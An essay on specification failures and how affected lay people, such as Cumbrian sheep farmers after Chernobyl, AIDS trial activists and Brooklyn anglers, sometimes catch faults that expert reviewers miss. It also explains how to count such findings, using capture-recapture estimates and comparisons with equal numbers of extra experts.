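# When affected lay groups catch specification failures that expert reviewers miss

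## What a specification failure is and how to count who catches it

A specification is a written statement of what a system, a clinical trial, a standard or a rule must do or measure. Organisations usually have trained professionals review one before anyone relies on it. This review catches many mistakes but is less effective at catching specification failures, in which the builder does everything the document asks and the need behind it still goes unmet. The people who live with the result often have no credentials in the field. Researchers have recorded them both identifying exactly what had gone wrong and raising false alarms in environmental disputes, medical research, website testing and, more recently, the testing of AI systems.

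The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the international standard for making web pages usable by disabled people. Power, Freire and colleagues, in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, describe a site whose home page met all the WCAG 2.0 criteria, even at the strictest level. Ten blind users still hit 51 problems on the site and rated six of them catastrophic. The auditors had checked only the home page, so ordinary breaches deeper in the site may explain some of these problems. But the study also found pages that correctly followed the rule on describing links and still left users unsure where the links led, which is a specification failure. By contrast, a page that shows its text only as a picture, leaving a blind visitor nothing to read, breaks the standard, as University of Illinois' *Why Automated Accessibility Testing Isn't Enough* points out. A careful reviewer can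 find that problem by checking the page against the rules.

### Requirement, assumption and specification

Software engineers have a precise way to locate this sort of fault. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s and published the mature version in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave states their central claim in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, where she writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

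The requirement, R, is a condition in the world that somebody wants to hold: when a passenger presses the button, the lift comes to the floor. The specification, S, covers only what the machine itself can sense or control, such as a floor sensor and a motor switch. Between the two stands the domain knowledge, K, which describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. A belief of this kind on which the specification depends is a domain assumption. The engineers have finished their job when K and S together guarantee R:

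K, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that a reader can deduce R from K and S with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson (1997) works through the lift example in *The meaning of requirements*, writing E where others write K. The machine has no direct access to the car's position, but the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. So a machine that switches the motor off when the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. That accuracy comes entirely from K. If a worn brake let the car travel 11 inches instead, the same machine would still satisfy S but stop the car almost three inches too high, and inspecting the software would not reveal why.

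The deduction can go wrong in three places.

K may be false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller releases the brake when engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so a parked car can release its brake on a hot day. He suggests that a similar error lay behind an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw, where the braking logic may have treated turning wheels as the sign that a plane was moving along the runway. A plane that aquaplanes on a wet runway can move fast without its wheels turning.

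R may be wrong or incomplete. For example, the requirement for a medicine bottle may be that small children cannot open it. The designer's beliefs about children's hands are correct, and the cap keeps children from opening the bottle. But a patient with arthritis cannot open it either, and no one had written down that patients like her must be able to.

S may also fall short of R even when K is true and R is right, often because someone set a threshold wrongly. Suppose everyone who steps off the kerb on green should reach the other side of a 12-metre road before the traffic moves. The planners know from a good survey that some regular users walk at 0.8 metres a second, but they set the green light at 10 seconds, which suits the average walker. The slower users are only 8 metres across when the light changes.

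The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on what the documents say. If the planners had just believed that everybody walks at 1.2 metres a second, the fault in the same crossing would be a false K. The distinction is still useful because it shows what a reviewer needs to know. A patient reviewer can check whether R follows from K and S using only the documents. Checking K itself requires knowing how people drive, walk, eat or work. Jackson adds that K has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, when habits may have changed in ways that are very hard to predict. He advises engineers to validate K through careful study and discussion with domain experts, but he doesn't say whether the arthritic patient counts as one.

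### Who is lay and who is expert

An affected lay group consists of people who live with the consequences of a specification and have no professional credential in its field. An expert reviewer is someone an organisation asks to check the specification because of their professional training in that field. Lack of training does not make a person affected. *The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods*, for instance, compared 19 expert with 57 non-expert judges of web pages. This comparison isolates the effect of training, so it cannot show what years of using a screen reader would add.

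Some people are hard to classify as lay or expert. A patient advocate who has sat on research committees for ten years has the illness but no medical degree, so by credentials she is lay. She has also read dozens of trial protocols, knows what a committee will accept and may have picked up the professionals' habits of thought along with their vocabulary. When she spots a missing outcome that the doctors overlooked, the insight may come from her illness, her committee work or both. Sociologists who write about experience-based expertise would call her a specialist in her own right. If a study recruits only such advocates, they may explain a fault more clearly than newcomers could, but they may also have stopped noticing things that would strike a newly diagnosed patient at once. A study that records how long its lay members have served can at least look for these differences.

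### What it takes to add information

The unit to count is the confirmed unique finding, which is a fault that one group reported, the other missed, and a later check showed to be real. Each part of this definition takes some work to apply.

A reported fault has to be confirmed by observation, for example by a repeated test or a field measurement. A vote among the reviewers who missed the fault is a poor substitute, since they may share the false assumption that hid it. The check also has to reproduce the conditions in which the fault was reported. An engineer who tests the handbrake complaint in a cool garage will record a false alarm, meaning a report that a later check did not confirm.

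People sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about the requirement, R. When Power and colleagues published their results, Andrew Kirkpatrick wrote in WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives* (2012), a discussion forum for accessibility specialists, that the issues were real problems for users but that he was not convinced they were accessibility problems for a standard to cover. More testing cannot settle that disagreement because it is about R, not the facts.

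Counting the failures that only one group caught requires a rule for when two reports describe the same fault. Lay people and professionals word things differently, so an analyst could mistake "I never know where this takes me" and "ambiguous link purpose" for two discoveries. Under one workable rule, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), a failure is new if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not deal with it. When comparing two groups, the analyst can count a lay complaint as unique only if repairing everything on the experts' list would not have removed it.

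Severity also matters, because one fault that stops people using a service may outweigh twenty that annoy them. Power and colleagues had their blind participants rate each problem as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic as soon as they encountered it. Affected people are often best placed to judge severity, but a group's ratings of the problems it found need some caution when they are used to score that group.

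The last thing to count is false alarms. Somebody has to investigate every report, so a group can double its flags and leave everyone worse off. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), AI scanners tried to rediscover known software vulnerabilities. Giving them extra generated context raised the number of candidate reports, but the gain in real vulnerabilities found was small and uncertain. Experts produce false alarms too. Power and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% of the problems that expert evaluators reported under WCAG 2.0 were not real, while the same experts missed 32% of the true ones. According to a summary of *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property*, another study of WCAG 2.0 evaluators, expertise mainly reduced false alarms and did little to improve detection of real problems. If that holds elsewhere, a raw count of flags would hide the main benefit of expertise.

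### The equal-numbers comparison

A lay group can also look useful merely because it adds reviewers. Any single reviewer misses some failures, and a second reviewer of the same kind will catch some of them.

Suppose a specification contains 100 faults. Twenty of them depend on facts about daily life that no expert knows, and each expert has an independent 30% chance of spotting any one of the other 80. Five experts will then find about 67 faults, and ten will find about 78. Since adding five experts reveals about eleven new faults, an organiser who adds five patients instead and sees eleven new faults can't conclude from that count alone that the patients' experience made the difference. Under these assumptions, however, no number of experts can find more than 80 of the faults.

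The fair test therefore compares the original experts plus a lay group with the original experts plus an equal number of additional experts, with the same hours and instructions. *HoF-Bench* uses a similar design, with AI models in place of people. Splitting a fixed number of scanning passes across different models found more vulnerabilities than using them all on one, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. This does not show that lay people supply the right variety for a given specification. A toxicologist added to a panel of engineers also brings variety, so a more demanding test would draw the extra experts from a neighbouring field.

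### Estimating what both groups missed

Suppose experts review a specification and find 40 real faults, and a lay group working separately finds 25. Ten faults are on both lists, so the experts found 30 that the lay group missed, the lay group found 15 that the experts missed, and together they found 55. The number of faults that both groups missed is still unknown.

Biologists had the same problem when counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the usual solution, capture-recapture, to Petersen's 1896 estimate of fish migrating into the Limfjord and Lincoln's 1930 estimate of waterfowl. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers, who had already tried the method in testing, began applying it to inspections in 1992 to estimate how many faults reviewers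 had missed.

The reasoning is short. The lay group found 10 of the experts' 40 faults, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding all the others, then its 25 faults are a quarter of everything there is, and the total is 100. In symbols, with N for the total, the chance that both groups find a given fault is the product of their separate chances:

10/N = (40/N) × (25/N), so N = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

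That leaves 45 faults that nobody has found. This figure is much less certain than it looks. Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate for two searchers who each look for everything. With these numbers, it gives about 50 missed faults with a standard deviation of about 24, so one standard deviation either way is a range of 25 to 74.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger worry than sampling error. The formula assumes that the set of faults stays fixed, that the analyst matches the two lists correctly, that one group's finding a fault does not change the other's chance of finding it, and that every fault is equally easy to find. If the analyst fails to match just two of the ten shared faults, the estimate rises from 100 to 125 and the analyst wrongly credits the lay group with two unique findings.

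The assumption of equal difficulty fails most often, and how it fails determines whether the estimate is too high or too low. In one case, the true total is still 100 and the two tallies are still 40 and 25, but 40 of the faults are easy to find and 60 are hard. The experts find 28 easy faults and 12 hard ones, and the lay group finds 20 and 5. Even if the groups work independently within each class, they will on average share 14 easy faults (28 × 20/40) and one hard fault (12 × 5/60). The overlap is then 15, and the estimate drops to 67.

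In the next case, the groups specialise. Half of the 100 faults are technical and half concern daily life. The experts find 30 technical faults and 10 from daily life, while the lay group finds 5 and 20. The expected overlap is three technical faults and four from daily life, or seven in total, so the estimate rises to 143.

| Pattern of detection | Found by both | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
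|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault equally easy to find | 10 | 55 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Both groups catch the same easy faults | 15 | 50 | 67 | 17 | 50 |
| Each group specialises | 7 | 58 | 143 | 85 | 42 |

Epidemiologists, who use the method to count patients or drug users from overlapping lists, warn of errors in the same two directions. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* notes that the estimate of unobserved people is too low when people on one list are more likely to appear on the other, and too high when they are less likely to. The second row of the table is the dangerous case, because the review looks nearly complete when half of the faults remain. Webster and Kemp similarly point out that when a subgroup is much harder to find, both searchers can miss nearly all of it and still think they searched well. A false assumption shared by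 experts and lay people would have this effect.

Tests on real documents support this. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from software professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. One expert group and one lay group supply only two captures, the equivalent of two inspectors.

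An analyst with only two lists cannot tell which row of the table a study is in. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources because testing whether two are independent requires a third. The equal-numbers comparison provides three lists, two from expert panels and one from a lay group. If the second panel's list overlaps the first far more than the lay list does, the lay group is probably looking in different places, and its low overlap with the experts is no longer good evidence that many faults remain undiscovered.

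Counting faults also gives a fault that occurs every day the same weight as one that occurs once in ten years. Li and colleagues instead bound the probability that the next use of an AI system will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen level. The method relies on the domain assumption that test tasks represent real use, or that a correction for the difference is known. If the test set has no screen-reader sessions, the bound can be low and still not apply to blind users.

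We also need to count the lay group's false alarms. Suppose the group made 60 separate reports, and investigators checked them all and found that 25 were real faults and 35 were false alarms. The group's precision, the share of its reports that a check confirmed, is 25/60, or 42%. The experts had already found ten of the 25 real faults, so the 60 investigations produced 15 new ones, or one for every four investigations.

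Whether that is a good return depends on the alternative. Suppose a second expert panel of equal size made 50 reports, of which 40 were real, but 32 of those were already on the first panel's list. Its precision would be 80%, nearly twice the lay group's, but it would have found only eight new faults, with more than six investigations for each. The lay group would be the better addition, unless its 15 new faults were cosmetic and the panel's eight included a catastrophic one. Reports that nobody has checked should not be counted as either real faults or false alarms. If investigators had checked only 45 of the lay group's 60 reports and confirmed the same 25, its precision would be somewhere between 42%, if none of the 15 unchecked reports were real, and 67%, if all of them were.

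## Historical cases of local knowledge correcting expert models

The best-known cases of lay people correcting experts can't be used to count the faults that only one group found. That would take a separate list of faults from each group and a check on every item, and these cases have neither. Sociologists and planners reconstructed them afterwards from interviews, meetings and official papers. The cases are detailed enough, though, that a reader can often see which assumption was false, who objected to it and what happened when somebody checked.

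### Sheep farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the British uplands. By mid-May, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had found lamb from the Cumbrian fells, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. According to Nisbet (2026), *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales on 20 June for three weeks. Scotland followed with its own restrictions. The restrictions covered around 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

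The requirement was that no lamb above the limit should reach the shops, and the specification was a three-week ban. Two beliefs about caesium connected them. The first was correct: lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. After 21 days without any new intake, the fraction left is

2^(−21/12) ≈ 0.30

A lamb that started at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram would therefore end just under the limit, and the lambs in the May samples would have needed only about a week to fall below it.

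The second belief was that the new grass would be clean because caesium would bind to the soil, as scientists had seen it do in lowland clay. But upland soil is acid and peaty, and caesium in it remains available to plant roots, so the sheep kept eating it. Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) found in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* that in untreated lambs, each becquerel eaten per day corresponded to 1.61 becquerels per kilogram of muscle. At that ratio, a lamb that ate about 620 becquerels a day would stay at the limit however long the ministry waited. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

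The farmers could see that the forecast had failed, but scientists found the soil error behind it. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* (Bell and Shaw, 2005) describes years of research in which scientists first blamed the soil's lack of clay and later also gave a large role to its high organic content. The standard account of the case is Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), based on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others. Some ecologists told his team that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that its advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. If their recollection is accurate, adding an ecologist to the panel could have corrected the forecast without the farmers' help.

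### What the farmers knew about grass and markets

The farmers contributed their knowledge of how a hill farm runs. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for longer, so that caesium levels would drop before sale. The science behind this advice was sound. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) found that caesium in sheep dropped when a farmer brought them down to enclosed pasture and rose again on the open fell. But hill farms have too little valley grass to keep the lambs there longer, and farmers sell them in late summer and autumn partly to avoid running out. One farmer told Wynne's team that the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that selling twenty lambs leaves more grass for the next twenty, which then fatten faster, while keeping them all damages the next year's lamb crop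 too.

This was a false domain assumption, which the farmers identified from knowledge the officials lacked. The best confirmation is that the government changed course on 18 August, introducing a scheme called Mark and Release in response to overgrazing. Inspectors held a radiation counter against each live sheep. Farmers could sell and move an animal over the limit if it carried a paint mark, but nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test.

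The new rules required a farmer to give at least five days' notice of how many sheep he meant to sell and at which market, then gather them and wait for the inspectors. This left him little room to choose when to sell, which Nisbet describes as a complex craft judgement involving prices, pasture, disease and the condition of the ewes. The paint mark also sharply lowered the price of the sheep. Lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, kept them on clean grass until the caesium had gone and sold them at a good profit. Hill farmers who followed official advice to wait could lose their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Anyone who sold sheep for a living had reason to foresee these problems, which food-safety experts had no particular reason to expect.

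The farmers also noticed that the measurements varied. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the inspector retested them. Retesting only the failures biases the results towards passing, because a contaminated sheep gets a second chance to pass while sheep that passed the first time are not checked again. This weakness seems not to have harmed consumers. Inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit, according to Nisbet.

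### The fenced plots

The farmers' most famous objection was to an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on hillside plots to see whether the sheep grazing there would absorb less caesium, and fenced the sheep in to keep each group on its own plot. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

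The published results do not fit this account very well. Beresford and colleagues (1989) reported that ewes on repeatedly treated pasture lost 18% of their body weight and ate 39% less herbage, and they linked the weight loss to the treatment. If the scientists fenced every group in the same way, fencing alone should have affected ewes on untreated plots just as much. Wynne knew of the paper and objects in a note that it ignores the possible effect of the fences, but he cites no other document on why the work stopped. *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident*, a 2016 review by Beresford, Fesenko and colleagues, gives another reason, that treating such large areas of rugged ground was impracticable. It also reports that powdered bentonite above a certain dose reduced the appetite of reindeer.

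The fence may still have contributed, for instance by keeping the ewes from moving to grass without bentonite on it. The farmers correctly predicted that sheep in the experiment would lose weight, but no one has confirmed that they had the right cause. This makes the example that writers most often use to show the value of the farmers' knowledge weaker than the one about valley grass.

### Sellafield

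Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from somewhere much closer than Chernobyl. Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site on the Cumbrian coast, lies near the crescent of hills that stayed under restriction after restrictions were lifted in the rest of the county. A reactor there caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale, and the authorities kept much of what happened secret. One farmer pointed out that steam from the cooling towers drifted onto the fells just where the contamination was worst.

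Scientists replied with a measurement of the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which gives the age of the material because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl, while material from Sellafield was typically older and nearer ten to one. For at least a year, government scientists told public meetings that the ratio ruled out Sellafield as the source. Wynne reports a later admission that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

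The farmers' strongest claim, that the caesium came from Sellafield and had nothing to do with Chernobyl, was wrong. A milder version was right: one farmer said, "I still think it was here before", and some of it was. The farmers also asked the ministry for measurements of the high fells from before 1986, but received figures for the lowland coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken any in the nearby uplands. The request therefore revealed a gap in the evidence, even though many of the farmers who made it were wrong about where the caesium came from.

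### Twenty-six years of restrictions

The number of restricted farms in England and Wales fell by about 90% by August 1990 and then hardly changed for a decade. During those years the farmers and some of the experts learned to work together. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. They continued to distrust central government, but came to trust scientists from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, who lived locally and spoke openly about what they did not know.

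In 1997 the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, asked farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to the testing. The options included compulsory use of improved pasture and slow-release capsules of Prussian blue, a pigment that binds caesium in the gut. Farmers or other groups rejected many as harmful to protected land, bad for the natural image of upland lamb, poor value or impossible on a large scale. Nisbet, who co-wrote the board's report, thinks this process worked well. The process kept out some poor replacements but left the old rules in place for another 15 years.

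The restrictions finally ended because radiation specialists found a fault in the threshold, which was a limit per kilogram and took no account of how much lamb people eat. At the standard conversion factor of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts per becquerel of caesium-137, an adult would have to eat about 77 kilograms of lamb at the limit in a year to receive 1 millisievert, the usual reference level for long-term exposure. New international guidance in 2007 and 2009 recommended judging such cases by dose. The Food Standards Agency then surveyed the sheep and estimated that even the more highly exposed consumers would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year. On 1 June 2012 it lifted the remaining restrictions, which according to The Independent covered 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria. Farmers had often asked how long the controls would last, but a few in Wales worried that removing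 them would damage the reputation of their lamb.

Officials and farmers in Cumbria disagreed about sheep again in 2001, during a foot-and-mouth epidemic. In Lancaster University's *Local knowledge and control*, a person who worked in agriculture describes officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that they expected to find based on their records. The search was in May, but the records came from a June count two years earlier, when there would have been many more animals because the lambs were still on the farms. This may well be another false assumption that any shepherd could have corrected, but the account rests on one person's recollection.

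### AIDS activists and the design of trials

A clinical trial's protocol is also a specification: it sets out who may take part, what they may take and what the researchers will measure. In the late 1980s, American researchers testing AIDS drugs wrote strict protocols. They excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside a given range or who had already taken certain medicines, and they sometimes threatened to expel participants who took other drugs without permission. They did this because any difference in how patients fare is easier to attribute to an experimental drug if the patients are alike and take only that experimental drug.

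Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes Terry Sutton, an activist with an eye infection that threatened to blind him. He wanted to join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, but he was barred under a rule meant to keep the data clean, because he had already taken a different drug for the same infection. Shortly before his death in 1989, Sutton told a newspaper that his roommate was putting off treatment so that he would still qualify when a better trial came along.

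Activists argued that the rules were also spoiling the data. The researchers had assumed that participants would follow the protocol, but people who expected to die and saw a trial as their only route to a promising drug had strong reasons not to. Some lied about their medical history to enroll, and others secretly took forbidden medicines after joining.

Suppose a drug in a trial cuts the death rate from 20% to 10%. If 30% of the comparison group secretly obtain the drug and 20% of the treated group stop taking it, the death rates become 17% and 12%. The gap is halved, so the researchers need about four times as many participants to detect it equally reliably. They may not know why, because participants who broke the rules have good reason to hide it.

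Epstein gives no figures for how many did so, and he relies mainly on activists' accounts. The general case against strict protocols was not new either. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and an authority on trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the mess of ordinary practice because doctors have to treat ordinary patients. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, passed the distinction on to activists in 1988. The activists had found experts who already agreed with them, and they added first-hand knowledge of how patients were behaving inside the trials.

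Researchers later accepted broader entry rules, more varied participants and the use of other medicines during a trial. Activists also gained seats on the committees that oversaw AIDS research and helped change the official definition of AIDS, which had omitted HIV-related conditions that affect women. It is difficult to say how much of this they achieved by being right, because they also put pressure on officials and researchers. In 1988, more than a thousand people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and in 1990 a similar number protested at the National Institutes of Health. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the protocols, and activists could influence whether they did.

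The leading activists also did not remain lay people in the everyday sense. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one to researchers, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Another activist said of her own role, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, so they may have known little about the obstacles that kept drug users or poor women out of trials, though they campaigned for both groups to have access.

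### Placebos, blood tests and fast approval

Placebo arms were a more difficult issue. In a placebo-controlled trial, some participants receive a dummy pill, and if the outcome is survival, researchers have to wait until enough people have died to compare the groups. Activists considered this cruel in a fatal disease. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) describes a 1988 protest at Harvard Medical School where activists handed students a mock course outline that included the question of whether trial subjects were genuine volunteers or had been coerced. Activists also objected on the practical grounds that desperate people will try to find out what is in their capsules. Some participants in early trials of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, had their capsules analysed, and some shared their pills.

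But the AZT trial is also a good argument for placebos. When it stopped early, in September 1986, 19 people in the placebo group had died and one in the AZT group. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that a senior US health official said that month that the drug held "great promise". The FDA approved it early the next year. A looser comparison, such as one with patients from earlier years, would have left more room for doubt. Once AZT was available, researchers could test new drugs against it in equally sick patients, which answered much of the ethical objection to placebos.

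Activists also pressed for the use of surrogate markers, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. The main candidate was the CD4 count, the number of a certain kind of immune cell in the blood. The count falls as the disease advances, and a drug can raise it within weeks, while a difference in survival may take years to appear. In the earlier notation, R is a longer life, S is a higher CD4 count, and K is the belief that a drug that raises the count also lengthens life. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, largely on CD4 evidence, and the next year it adopted formal rules for accelerated approval.

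CD4 counts then turned out to be an unreliable guide to survival. Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial of 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms, compared taking AZT immediately with waiting until the disease progressed. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, against 94% of those who had waited, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The first results came out in 1993 and raised the possibility that activists had helped to speed up the approval of drugs based on a measure that did not predict survival as well as they had hoped.

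The movement split when some of its leading figures, particularly on the East Coast, moved back towards strict trials because they wanted firm evidence about what worked. Others accused them of conservatism and of losing touch with the people they spoke for. The argument peaked in 1994 over saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving it, and other AIDS groups objected strongly.

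The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995. Over the next two years, combinations that included protease inhibitors sharply reduced AIDS deaths, and a different marker, the amount of virus in the blood, proved a much better guide than CD4 counts alone. So the demand for fast approval on laboratory evidence looked right, then reckless, then largely right again, depending on the drug and the marker. Activists knew from having the disease how much harm delay did, but to learn whether a blood count predicted survival, they needed the kind of trial that some of them had opposed.

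### Anglers in Greenpoint and Williamsburg

Greenpoint and Williamsburg are neighbourhoods on the East River in Brooklyn, New York, with a long history of heavy industry. In the 1990s, as part of its Cumulative Exposure Project, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to estimate how much toxic material their residents took in from all sources combined. Jason Corburn, a scholar of city planning, describes the case in *Street Science* (2005).

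An exposure model of this kind multiplies how much of a substance is in a food by how much of the food people eat, and divides by body weight:

dose = concentration × daily intake / body weight

The agency estimated intake from standard data about what people eat, which described shoppers and left out people who ate fish they caught from the piers. Fish from the East River can carry mercury and PCBs, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Local people knew about the anglers because they saw them every day.

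A competent modeller could miss this. Suppose 2% of residents are anglers who eat 200 grams of river fish a day, everyone else eats none, and the safe limit is 20 grams a day. The neighbourhood average is 4 grams, a fifth of the limit, but each angler eats ten times the limit. A dietary survey might not help, because a random sample of 50 residents would have a 36% chance of including no anglers.

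The Watchperson Project, a neighbourhood organisation, surveyed the anglers about what they caught and ate, and the EPA used the information in its assessment. This is the easiest of the three cases to confirm, because anyone can visit the pier and find out whether people eat the fish. How much they eat is less certain, because people often misremember their diets and the organisation collecting the answers wanted the agency to act on them.

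The residents supplied the missing data on fish intake, and the agency supplied the contaminant concentrations and the toxicology. Anglers cannot taste PCBs, so on their own they could not have known whether the fish they ate was dangerous. The finding is about exposure, so it does not establish that the fish made anyone ill.

### Cases chosen because the lay group was right

These cases show that people without credentials can find faults that reviewers have missed, though not how often this happens. They also make it fairly clear how people do it. The farmers and the anglers' neighbours knew facts about daily life that a model depended on, and AIDS patients knew how people like them behaved when researchers weren't looking.

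The problem with these cases is how they were chosen for study. The abstract of *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* says that "in case after case" researchers had found local knowledge more sensitive to local realities than expert accounts, and that such cases had become favoured sites for study. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, made a related point about a book of such studies, apparently modelled on Wynne's, whose contributors interviewed local people after a local problem had arisen. Authors also return to the same successes. *The science of the lambs* (2009) retells the Cumbrian story in a book whose next chapter is about AIDS activists, and Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examine Wynne's farmers to illustrate a theory of expertise.

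Suppose a fraction p of all lay objections are right, and researchers are k times as likely to write up a right one as a wrong one. Then the share of right ones among the published cases is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose correct objections are k times as likely to be published as wrong ones. If half of all objections are correct and k is 4, then 80% of published objections are correct. The share is also 80% if only a tenth of all objections are correct and k is 36. Someone who knows only the published cases can't tell which of these is true, but an official deciding whether to investigate the next complaint would want to know.

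Selection also affects the evidence within each case. Wynne's team interviewed farmers after the forecasts had failed, when warnings that had come true were easier to remember than those that had not. To his credit, Wynne recorded the suspicions about Sellafield at length, and they are the closest his account comes to a list of false alarms.

The historical record also lacks the equal-numbers comparison, since nobody gave a second group of experts the same documents and the same time. The ecologists who say they warned the government, and Feinstein's paper on pragmatic trials, suggest that a wider range of experts would have caught some of these faults. Another panel of radiation scientists seems less likely to have discovered how quickly lambs strip a valley of grass, but both judgments are guesses without that comparison.

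To estimate how often lay objections are right, researchers would need a list of objections drawn up before anyone knew which were right, with the mistaken ones left in. A health department's log of every suspected disease cluster reported to it is much closer to such a list than a set of famous cases like the childhood leukaemia cluster in Woburn, Massachusetts.

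## What the historical cases show about expertise

Anyone choosing reviewers for the next specification needs to know why the farmers, patients and Brooklyn residents were right. If the farmers were right because they had worked with hill sheep for years, the ministry should look for people with practical experience. If they were right because they lived with the restrictions, it should look for people who bear the consequences, skilled or not. If they were right mostly because they did not think like radiation physicists, a land agent or an economist might have done as well. Scholars have defended a version of each explanation.

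### Uncertified specialists

Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work but not to do it oneself. The distinction comes from their own field, sociology, where someone who studies physicists learns to discuss the physics with them but hardly ever contributes to it.

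The argument for counting the farmers as experts starts with scientists. In a scientific dispute, the dozen or so researchers who work on the exact problem understand it much better than other scientists with the same degrees. The difference must therefore come from experience with the problem, which a person can have without a degree. The Cumbrian farmers had spent their working lives with sheep on the local fells, so they had contributory expertise and belonged among the experts. On this reading, the case was about two groups of specialists, one without formal qualifications, rather than about experts and the public.

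Recognizing expertise gained through experience widens the circle of experts but gives no reason to consult the public at large. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying all the farms just before Chernobyl and keeping the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have a right to be heard about their property, but they would still know nothing about grazing, and the farmers would know as much as before. By the same argument, a chemist with no experience of the problem has no more technical authority over it than any other citizen.

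Sometimes the theory supports less participation. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel, before spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited viewers to conclude that the transport was safe. But the test was less reassuring than it looked to untrained viewers. The organisers had removed the wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact to pierce the flask. That December, US agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel additive meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw a fireball and thought the additive had failed, but specialists noted that the crash was harsher than planned and that some passengers could have escaped. Like the famous lay successes, these examples are not a random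 sample, but they do show that careful observation is not enough to answer some questions.

The theory fits the earlier cases unevenly. It fits the valley grass case well, since only someone who had managed a hill flock could say how quickly lambs would strip the grass. It fits the radiation case less well. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with experience of sheep on "(mildly radioactive)" grassland, but nobody can see or smell caesium, and living near it for 30 years does not teach a person how it moves through peat. The theory also fits the Brooklyn anglers poorly. Collins and Evans reserve the word "expertise" for specialist abilities, and say that long experience of lying in bed does not make anyone an expert at it. Noticing that people eat fish from the pier takes no specialist ability either, yet the environmental agency's model left that fact out.

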